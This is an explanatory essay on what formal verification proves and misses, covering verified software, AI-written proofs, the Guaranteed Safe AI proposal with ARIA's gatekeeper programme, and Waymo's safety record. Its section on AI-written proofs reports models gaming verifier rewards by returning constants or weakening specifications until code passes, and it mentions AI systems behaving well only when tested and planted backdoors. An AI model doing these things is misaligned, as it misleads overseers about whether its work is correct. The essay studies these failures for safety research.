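- The underlying logic is consistent, and the prover has checked the proof correctly.

The developers know that the assumption about secrets is false, because timing can also reveal information. They therefore limit the confidentiality claim to the channels in the model. A buyer can compare each item with the intended use, which a coverage percentage alone does not allow.

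The list also predicts where faults appear. seL4's developers report no functional defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. This self-reported record counts only departures from the specification, so it would omit behaviour that follows the specification but surprises users. The developers still test the verified code, partly to check that the specification matches what they intended.

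The boundary between verified and unverified code was less clear in a recent dispute over cryptographic software. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, lists 13 vulnerabilities that formal verification had not prevented in two libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in part of the Signal messaging system. Bhargavan, a libcrux developer, replied in February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code. By June, Kobeissi's revised paper included four faults in the verified specifications and proofs, such as a wrong constant and a false proof.

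Bhargavan and Kobeissi agree on more than the dispute suggests. Bhargavan says that bugs have repeatedly appeared in unverified components, and that an older library, HACL\*, had specification errors twice in nine years. He also announced clearer documentation of what the proofs cover. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but he found that the two projects differ considerably in how well they document and manage these failures.

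### Does the specification require enough?

IronFleet's property coverage would be the same before and after the seven-line change, because the denominator never included the missing requirement. FVM's *Coverage metrics in formal verification*, the guide to a verification tool, calls this figure "assertion coverage" and presents a high value as a sign that the properties check the design effectively. This is true only if the properties are strict enough, so engineers have developed other ways to check whether they are.

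The simplest is a vacuity check, which looks for properties that hold trivially. For example, a system in which no request ever occurs satisfies "every request receives a reply". *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A search function is specified to return a position strictly between two given positions, and the program calls it with 0 and 1. No whole number lies between them, so the function cannot meet its specification. From that contradiction, Dafny proves that a list containing only 42 and 43 also contains 45.

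Mutation coverage tests whether a specification is too weak. An engineer makes slightly changed copies of a working program, called mutants, and runs the verifier on each. If a mutant behaves wrongly but still passes, the specification has a gap. *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, by Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, describes flipping one signal in one state of a circuit model and checking whether a property still holds. If it does, the property does not cover that signal in that state.

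For example, suppose a routine sorts numbers like this:

1. Start with an empty output list.
2. Take the next number, *x*, from the input.
3. Find the first number in the output that is greater than *x*, or the end of the list if there is none.
4. Insert *x* at that point.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no input is left, then return the output.

Given 3, 1, 2, a sorting routine returns 1, 2, 3. The engineer specifies only that the output must be in ascending order, and the verifier proves it, so property coverage is 100%. But the specification does not require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, so a routine that always returned an empty list would also pass.

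The table shows what happens to five faulty mutants under this specification and two stronger ones.

| Change to the routine | Output for 3, 1, 2 | Ascending order only | Order and same length | Order and same elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: use 0 instead of each number | 0, 0, 0 | passes | passes | fails |
| Step 4: insert *x* twice | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | passes | fails | fails |
| Step 5: stop one number early | 1, 3 | passes | fails | fails |
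| Step 4: always insert at the front | 2, 1, 3 | fails | fails | fails |
| Step 3: find the first smaller number | 3, 2, 1 | fails | fails | fails |
| **Mutation coverage** | | **40%** | **80%** | **100%** |

Mutation coverage is the share of faulty mutants that fail verification. "Same elements" must mean that each value appears as often in the output as in the input. Otherwise, the mutant that inserts every number twice would pass.

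Some changes are harmless and should not count. Changing step 3 to look for the first number greater than *or equal to* *x* gives the same output for plain numbers, so no specification of the output could reject the change. But if the routine sorts customer records by age, the same change reverses the order of customers who are the same age. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user needs, so deciding which changes to count in the denominator again requires judgement.

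Researchers have found gaps in specifications by mutating verified code and checking whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues used a tool that disables random pieces of code to rediscover the missing exactly-once requirement in IronFleet. This took an average of between 18 and 8,015 attempts, depending on which function they chose to change. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 Dafny programs. They examined some of the mutants that passed verification and found five weak specifications, or one per 241 lines of code.

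A mutant can also fail verification without violating the top-level specification. IronFleet's verifier requires the code to match a separate description of the protocol, so changing only the code usually breaks the proof even if the top-level specification allows the new behaviour. Counting that failure as a mutant caught by the top-level specification makes the specification look stronger than it is. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes one mutation-based score for Java specifications as a heuristic rather than a definitive verdict, and the same caution applies here.

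Proof cores take less computation than mutation, which needs a new verification run for every change. A solver can report which parts of a program it used in a single proof. Cadence's patent *Formal verification coverage metrics for circuit design properties* uses the term "proof core" for a part of the design that is sufficient to prove the property. Anything outside the core could change without breaking the proof. For the sorting routine with the order-only specification, the core leaves out step 2, because inserting *any* number at the right point keeps the list in order. This omission points directly to the missing requirement. But the core includes step 4, so it doesn't reveal that inserting *x* twice would also pass.

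Tomb and Joshi added this analysis to Dafny by labelling each statement and having the solver list the labels it used. They ran it on four bodies of code, including two Amazon encryption libraries. Total verification time rose by 20–73%, mostly because of a few very hard proofs. The analysis produced about 700 warnings, three-quarters of them about redundant assumptions or assertions. The most serious discovery was a contradiction in Dafny's own built-in axioms, which could have made proofs vacuous. The method can still miss gaps, because a solver sometimes lists statements that the proof did not need.

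### Requirements that nobody wrote and no code implements

Mutation coverage and proof cores both start from existing code, so they can reveal program behavior that the specification does not require, as with IronFleet's duplicate check. A requirement missing from both the code and the specification will go undetected.

Suppose the sorting routine handles a drone's distance readings and should discard any more than a second old, but nobody wrote that requirement down and no code implements it. With no code to mutate or to leave out of a proof core, both measures can reach 100% while the drone steers by stale data. The person who designs a system often writes its specification too, so a requirement missing from one is likely to be missing from the other. Chockler and colleagues likewise argue that behaviour a specification fails to capture has probably escaped the designer's attention.

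Finding these omissions requires information from outside the program, such as a hazard analysis, an incident report or a comparison with a similar product. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that someone who didn't write the specification write tests for it. Those tests still depend on someone thinking of the hazard, and people disagree about whether anyone could specify real-world harm completely.

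### When AI writes the proofs

AI models can now write much of this kind of software. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) defines "vericoding" as AI-written code with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three AI agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 small tasks in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Each agent had to turn an English description into a formal specification, write the code and prove it correct. The agents completed up to 59 tasks, compared with one for the best systems in CLEVER's original evaluation. They wrote code and proved that it met the benchmark's human-written reference specification in 68% to 92% of the cases where that specification was sound.

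The reference specifications were faulty in 80 of CLEVER's 161 tasks, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) had tested the same specifications automatically on sample inputs and outputs, and reported defects in only 18. A specification can therefore pass an automatic check and still be wrong.

Weak specifications are a particular problem when developers use a verifier to train a model. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that earned full reward by returning a constant wherever the specification allowed it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the model weakens the specification until its code passes. The training system compares the submitted specification with the original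 and scores any weakened version below an honest partial proof, but this does not fix an original specification that is already weak.

*SpecRL* (2026) instead rewards models that write specifications according to the share of plausible wrong outputs their specifications reject. The order-only sorting specification would score lower because it accepts 1, 3 as the result of sorting 3, 1, 2. But another AI model generates the wrong outputs, so the score depends on which mistakes that model produces.

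The bugs in a larger AI-written program were in familiar places. A team of ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files under 1 GB. The proofs also cover the compression method, which matters because a program that only copied the file would satisfy the first property. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a blogger removed the proofs and had another AI agent attack the code. More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified part.

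Two bugs turned up outside lean-zip's verified code. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The other was in lean-zip's unverified archive reader, which crashes on a 156-byte file that gives a false, enormous size for its contents. The reader doesn't check the stated size, and no specification required it to. Mutating the reader would have shown that it had no specification, but not that this check was missing. Comparing it with the standard unzip program, which does check the size, exposes the omission.

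Lean itself has accepted a false proof. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a text operation that gave one answer in Lean's logic and another in its compiled code. Trail of Bits, a security company, derived a contradiction from the two answers and used it to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The fault was outside the kernel, the small program that checks Lean's proofs, and it affected only proofs whose writers chose to trust compiled code. Lean lists that choice among a proof's assumptions, so a careful reader could spot it. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

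Sosso and colleagues found 13 more CLEVER tasks where the English description had at least two reasonable readings and the agent had formalised a different one from the one in the benchmark. A verifier can prove that the two specifications differ, but only the person who wanted the program can say which one they meant.

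## The proposal for AI with guaranteed safety

Compilers, kernels and collision-avoidance networks each do one well-defined job. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof to AI systems with much broader tasks, from helping people at home to designing molecules. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Clark Barrett, who helped build the Reluplex solver. Each system would come with a certificate stating an upper limit on its probability of causing harm. Critics doubt that anyone can describe the physical world well enough for that limit to mean much.

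### What the certificate would assert

The proposal has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against both. If the check succeeds, the verifier issues a certificate of this form:

*P*(the system violates *S*, in world *M*) ≤ δ

*S* is the specification, *M* is the world model and δ is a level of risk society has agreed to accept. If δ is zero, the certificate is a proof that the system never violates *S* in *M*.

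The real world may differ from *M*, so Dalrymple and colleagues want *M* to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to allow for more than can really happen. *M* doesn't have to predict everything. For human behaviour, they suggest listing a range of things people might do and proving that the system is safe whichever of them happens.

A developer could verify the AI model itself, or leave the model unexamined and verify each plan or program it produces before anyone uses the output. The second arrangement is called a gatekeeper.

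The definition of "guaranteed safe" is looser than the name suggests, because it also allows an estimate of the risk limit that would become correct given unlimited computing time. Real computations have to stop, and the estimate could still be too low when they do.

### Why its supporters think tests cannot suffice

Developers currently rely on tests and on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that failing to find faults doesn't show that there are none. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could even plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to find.

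Relying on tests also means assuming that conditions in use will be similar to those in the tests. Conditions change over time, partly because of AI itself, and attackers look for inputs that testers missed. An AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

Even without these problems, showing that a failure rate is low takes a lot of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that averages one random failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one per million miles, the developer would need about three million failure-free miles.

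The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while the modern failure rate is below 0.4% per decade. The paper attributes this improvement to better theory. That is good evidence for using theory as well as trial and error, but weaker evidence for using proof, because bridge engineers relied on approximate models, measured materials and generous safety margins.

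### Grades for each component

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
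| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks recognising human concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Written by AI from parts that humans have audited | The same, using the system's internal states |
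| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything humans want, in every context | The same, starting with the likeliest failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known amount left uncovered |
| 9 | | | Valid limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The levels rank verification methods but don't measure hazard coverage. Level 8 comes closest to a coverage figure because it depends on how much of the system's range of states the verifier has searched. However, that figure includes only states in the model, so it doesn't account for hazards the model omits.

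The ACAS Xu properties show that high grades don't guarantee broad hazard coverage. They concern only a network's inputs and outputs, so they hold whatever the other aircraft does. That arguably puts them at level 5 for the world model, the top grade, with a level 9 verifier. The networks can still cause a collision, because the specification is only at level 3 and covers a small part of the problem. A single overall grade would hide this weakness, and even three separate grades don't show which hazards the specification leaves out.

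### A robot that must never release a toxin

Suppose a robot mixes chemicals in a sealed cabinet, following plans written by an AI model. Its operators never want it to release a toxin. They can make this precise by requiring the concentration of each listed gas in the room to stay below the legal workplace limit.

For a limit on the risk of release to mean anything, the world model must include at least:

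- what is in every bottle, allowing for residues and wrong labels
- how those substances react at any temperature the robot can produce
- how accurately the arm pours and how often it drops things
- how the airflow, seals and filters work, including during a power cut
- when people open the door, refill a bottle or take waste away
- how gas spreads from a leak into the room

If the model leaves out people, for instance, the certificate applies only to a laboratory that nobody enters. If the specification is defined in terms of harm rather than gas concentrations, the model also needs to represent who is in the room and how each dose would affect them.

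Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of a release is at most one in a million over 1,000 liquid transfers. The model treats acid and bleach as safe when handled separately, but it omits the residue left in a shared waste bottle. In the real laboratory, acid sometimes meets bleach in that bottle and produces chlorine. The verifier's certificate is still correct for the modelled laboratory.

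Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a plan that is always safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Adding the risk δ that the certificate already allows gives:

probability of a real release ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With δ at one in a million and *n* at 1,000, the limit changes as follows.

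| Chance that the model is wrong at each transfer | Limit on the probability of a release |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |

These are worst-case limits, because most modelling errors won't release anything, so the laboratory need only count errors that could lead to a release. But keeping the total near one in a million still requires fewer than about one such error per billion transfers. Showing this with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about three billion transfers without such an error, or 5,700 years at one transfer a minute. The proof reduces the need to test the plan, but the laboratory still needs evidence that the model is accurate, and some of that evidence has to come from experiments.

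The formula also assumes that ε applies to whichever plan the AI chooses. Suppose one plan in 10,000 passes the verifier only because the world model omits the waste-bottle reaction, and that such plans are the quickest because they skip a rinse. A plan picked at random has a 0.01% chance of being dangerous. If the AI compares 10,000 independent plans and picks the quickest, the chance that its choice is dangerous rises to 63%. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that this effect, known as Goodhart's law, can occur when a system optimises against an imperfect specification. It applies equally to an imperfect world model.

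The operators can reduce the risk by making the model more cautious, for example by assuming that a waste bottle may contain anything in the inventory. The proof then covers the missing reaction, but the robot will refuse a lot of harmless work. The operators can also fit a gas sensor that triggers a backup system when readings differ from the model's predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend both monitoring and a backup, since switching a system off is not always safe.

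The proposal also includes certifying a system for a limited period and then checking it again. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, the limit for ten transfers is 0.1%. But over a hundred such runs, the limit rises back to 9.5%, unless the checks between runs find errors in the model.

### Can anyone model the physical world?

A robot in a sealed cabinet is a fairly easy case. Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers involve whole human bodies or societies, and critics argue that nobody has the rules or the data to model these. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell with a minimal genome, which was about the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Even with complete rules, a simulation would need accurate starting data. In 2024, researchers mapped a fragment of human brain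 about a millionth the size of the whole organ, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

The critics add that a proof that a drone can't hurt anyone would be very valuable, yet no manufacturer offers one. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but their proofs covered bugs in the code, not whether the lander would reach the ground intact.

One reply from supporters is that physicists already have equations that cover everything in ordinary life. This is probably true, but it doesn't help much, because nobody can solve those equations for a cell. Scientists use approximations instead, many of which depend on measurements as well as basic physics.

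A better reply is that proofs do not always need a simulation. The energy of an ideal weight on a spring stays constant, so an engineer can prove, without calculating the weight's path, that it will never move past a certain point. Safety certificates for controllers work similarly. But nobody knows of an equally simple rule for a brain or a large neural network.

The most practical reply is to design systems so that the necessary proof is easy. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine makes only sequences with a valid digital signature mostly involves software and cryptography, whereas proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless would require an enormous amount of biology. Whoever signs the sequences must then make the biological judgement, as committees already do in laboratories when they approve risky work. Buyers also need to know that their machine matches the design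 in the proof, which requires inspections or hardware that erases its keys when somebody tampers with it.

Some of this dispute is about which claim the supporters are making. Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that cannot make listed pathogens, but also an AI agent that would keep the risk of harmful uses of any sequence below a set limit. The critics' argument is strong against the agent but weak against the machines.

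The paper also responds to the objection that the world is too complex to model. Its first response is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which would make the resulting limit less strict. This is right, but the limit may become too weak to be useful, as with the robot.

Second, the paper argues that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a safety certificate has to cover every plan the system might follow. The AI's model might also be impossible for people to read or check.

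Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. A tester who assumes that future users will resemble current ones, for example, is relying on an unwritten model. A written world model at least makes such assumptions explicit, though it doesn't make them more accurate.

### Large networks and small checkers

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, criticises the proposal in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He distinguishes four levels: properties, the specification, the implementation and reality. Errors can enter between any two levels, which fits the finding that bugs in verified software tend to appear at the edges of what has been proved.

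Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a language model with only a few billion weights is far too large for formal verification tools. The networks in the verification competition were much smaller. He raises the problem of rounding errors as well.

A gatekeeper avoids both problems because it never has to verify the network. If an AI model produces a plan and a proof that the plan is safe, a small program can check the proof regardless of how the model found it. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model can be simpler than the system it helps to check, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. That comparison works where people know the rules, as they do for chess and much software, but the rules for what happens after a chatbot gives someone medical advice are much harder to write down.

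Hatfield-Dodds's main objection therefore still applies to gatekeepers. He thinks the proposal shifts the problem to showing that the world model is accurate, and he would prefer developers to spend the time listing threats directly. A world model requires that list anyway, so the extra work is in making it formal. A formal model lets a computer search for combinations of events that people would miss, and lets a regulator dispute a specific assumption. That seems worthwhile for the robot, whose parts and chemicals the operators can list, but less clearly so for a general-purpose assistant.

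He also rejects the idea of replacing general AI with verified, task-specific software. He expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning on the tasks best suited to machine learning. Anyone can also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and then taking that action.

### Systems that resist specification

Galois, an American company that does contract research on formal methods, raises a different concern in *Specifications Don't Exist*, which distinguishes difficult problems from merely expensive ones. A verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, would be expensive, but engineers know roughly how to build one because the verified compiler CompCert already exists. A verified web browser would be difficult because nobody can state exactly what a browser should do.

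According to Galois, useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about. The system being specified also has a clear boundary, its designers and users agree on what it should do, and small changes to it don't require a new specification. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and small kernels fit this description, and they are the main successes of formal verification.

The PDF document format fits less well, even though it has a published standard and many working readers. People blame the reader software when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Galois spent several years on a formal specification but could not classify most of the files in a large collection as good or bad. The finished specification did not match real readers or settle how they should behave.

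This is strong evidence about complete specifications, but a safety specification can be much narrower. Galois itself gives the example of Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out memory errors in ordinary code without anyone defining what the program is for. A browser could have the same protection. The laboratory robot's specification is also manageable, since legal limits for gases already exist. "Never harm anyone" is not manageable, because people disagree about what counts as harm and it has no clear boundary.

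Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and expect AI to help, for instance by finding cases where two draft specifications disagree. That would be useful, but somebody would still have to choose between the drafts. Galois expects AI to make proofs easy enough to write that people can verify every compiler and small kernel. It expects specification to be the obstacle after that, because even Claude can't tell people what to want.

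The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a portfolio, with several layers of protection and early work on modest targets such as verified sensors and remote kill switches. On this moderate view, proof is one layer that removes certain faults very reliably, and most of the remaining risk comes from differences between the specification and the world.

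### Where Safeguarded AI stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees, and so to build support for allowing powerful AI to act only through gatekeepers. By April 2025, ARIA had funded nine teams to work on quantitative guarantees for AI in such settings, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

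The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, took over as director. In her revised plan of May 2026 (see *Safeguarded AI*), she acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

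Cybersecurity is urgent because AI has become good at finding software flaws. The world-model problem is also much smaller for attacks that work by sending data to a computer, because engineers can in principle describe everything such an attack could do. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, limits its claims to these attacks and excludes deceiving staff, tampering with suppliers, faulty configuration and physical side channels. It estimates that the included attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs of every relevant program would not prevent most of the cost.

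Proofs also take much less work to produce than they used to. Verifying 9,300 lines of code for seL4 took about 27 person-years. In the 2025 vericoding benchmark, general-purpose AI models wrote verified programs from given specifications for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs multiply, which is close to Galois's prediction. The programme is funding tools to help people examine those specifications and assumptions.

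ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of threats may omit real attacks and that the trusted parts of a system may fail in use. It therefore planned to pair proof teams with an independent red team. In each eight-week cycle, a proof team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and the proof team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing its next target. A record of which attacks succeeded, and whether each exploited the specification, the threat list or a trusted part, would be some of the best evidence available on what proofs miss.

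By December 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with targets that include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android phones. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, reports no results from them yet. It does report that a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes involved. The page doesn't describe any AI system operating in the physical world with a certified limit on harm, which was the programme's original aim.

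The best demonstrations that ARIA cites came from outside ARIA. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) cites HACMS, an American military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. Its engineers built verified flight-control software, including for a crewed helicopter, that expert red teams could not break. Ammann also cites the AI-written proof that a compression program returns the original data. Both are impressive, but they concern how software behaves, and neither required a model of chemistry, biology or society. Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027.

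## Waymo's road record and the hazards it did not reveal

A proof about a physical system depends on an accurate model of the world, but developers can assess a fleet on public roads without one, by counting what happens. The driverless cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same city streets. In November 2026, California nevertheless barred them from its freeways as an "imminent hazard", a finding that can be correct even though their crash rate on city streets is low.

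### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crash count with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
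|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals here account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human crash rate as exact.

Waymo calculates the human rate, or benchmark, from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set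 off airbags.

Waymo's crash record is strong evidence about the outcomes it measures. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault, and federal rules require Waymo to report all of them. About 55 serious crashes would have to be missing from the data to erase the apparent reduction in serious-injury crashes. Outside researchers can download the data and repeat the analysis, and the methods have passed peer review. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

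Some of the comparison's choices favour Waymo. Its cars sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people to hurt, although this can't explain the fall in airbag deployments. The comparison also counts only crashes in which a Waymo is touched, so it leaves out a crash where a Waymo makes another driver swerve into a third car. The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 12 airbag crashes at intersections, against an expected 241 for human drivers, but 34 front-to-rear ones, against an expected 57. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) raise another limitation, which is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

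### What zero crashes can prove

Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and it lists this as a 100% reduction. The strength of this evidence depends on the distance driven.

If crashes happen independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

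Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the following bounds, in serious crashes per million miles.

| City | Miles driven | Upper bound on Waymo's rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's safety record is convincing in Los Angeles but not yet in Atlanta, because average human drivers would have a 15% chance of avoiding a serious crash over the distance Waymo has driven there.

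Deaths are rarer still. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no more deadly than human drivers. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

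Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but the company says it still can't make a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone, so it combines them with serious injuries. This is better than leaving deaths out, but it means the 95% figure is not an estimate of lives saved.

### School buses, closed lanes and police officers

Several of Waymo's most serious problems in 2025 and 2026 were discovered without anyone being hurt. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be about to cross the road. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

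Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. Every affected car already had the new version when Waymo filed the report, so the share of vehicles repaired, the usual measure of a recall, was 100% from the start. But on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in The Machine Record, a press-based register of robot incidents.

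The incidents after the fix show that the hazard was still there, though the fix may have reduced it. Austin is one of two cities where Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, and Waymo's earlier figures show that its total mileage there almost doubled in the first half of 2026. Even if the fix had halved the rate per mile, a large share of the incidents could have come after it.

A similar problem arose with closed freeway lanes. CBT News, a trade outlet, reports that a car in Phoenix failed to respond to signs closing a ramp on 11 April 2026. Eight more incidents followed in Phoenix on 19 April, and seven cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo paused its freeway rides. It also recalled 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026) and began installing new software on 16 June, according to the recall summary, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction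 zones* (2026). Waymo later resumed the rides.

The incidents then started again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol officers during a traffic break, in which they were slowing all the traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

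California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones" with workers and equipment present (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that these incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed incidents on 18 May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

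Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated". But it also stopped driverless freeway rides in every other market. Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets in California.

The recalls from this period were as follows.

| Date | Hazard | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Driving into gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 |
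| December 2025 | Moving off while a school bus is still signalling | 2,895 in the later inquiry |
| May 2026 | Driving into flooded roads | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Entering closed freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 |

The figure for the first recall is from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), and the flooding figure is from its *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The totals count every car that runs the software, so they rise mainly because the fleet has grown. They don't show how many cars made the mistake or how dangerous it was. The flooding recall is also an example of poor degradation because, on faster roads, a car that detected a possibly impassable flood might slow down without stopping, according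 to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### Why the crash rate and the freeway ban can both be right

Waymo's crash comparison doesn't include freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles to compare. The comparison's 271.3 million miles are therefore almost no help in judging whether Waymo's cars can handle a closed lane at 65 miles per hour.

The DMV was also judging a hazard, while the comparison counts only harm. A car moving at speed among road workers is hazardous even if it misses everyone. The eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions, but eleven is too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each incident had the same independent chance of ending in a collision, the exact version of the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 24% on that chance.

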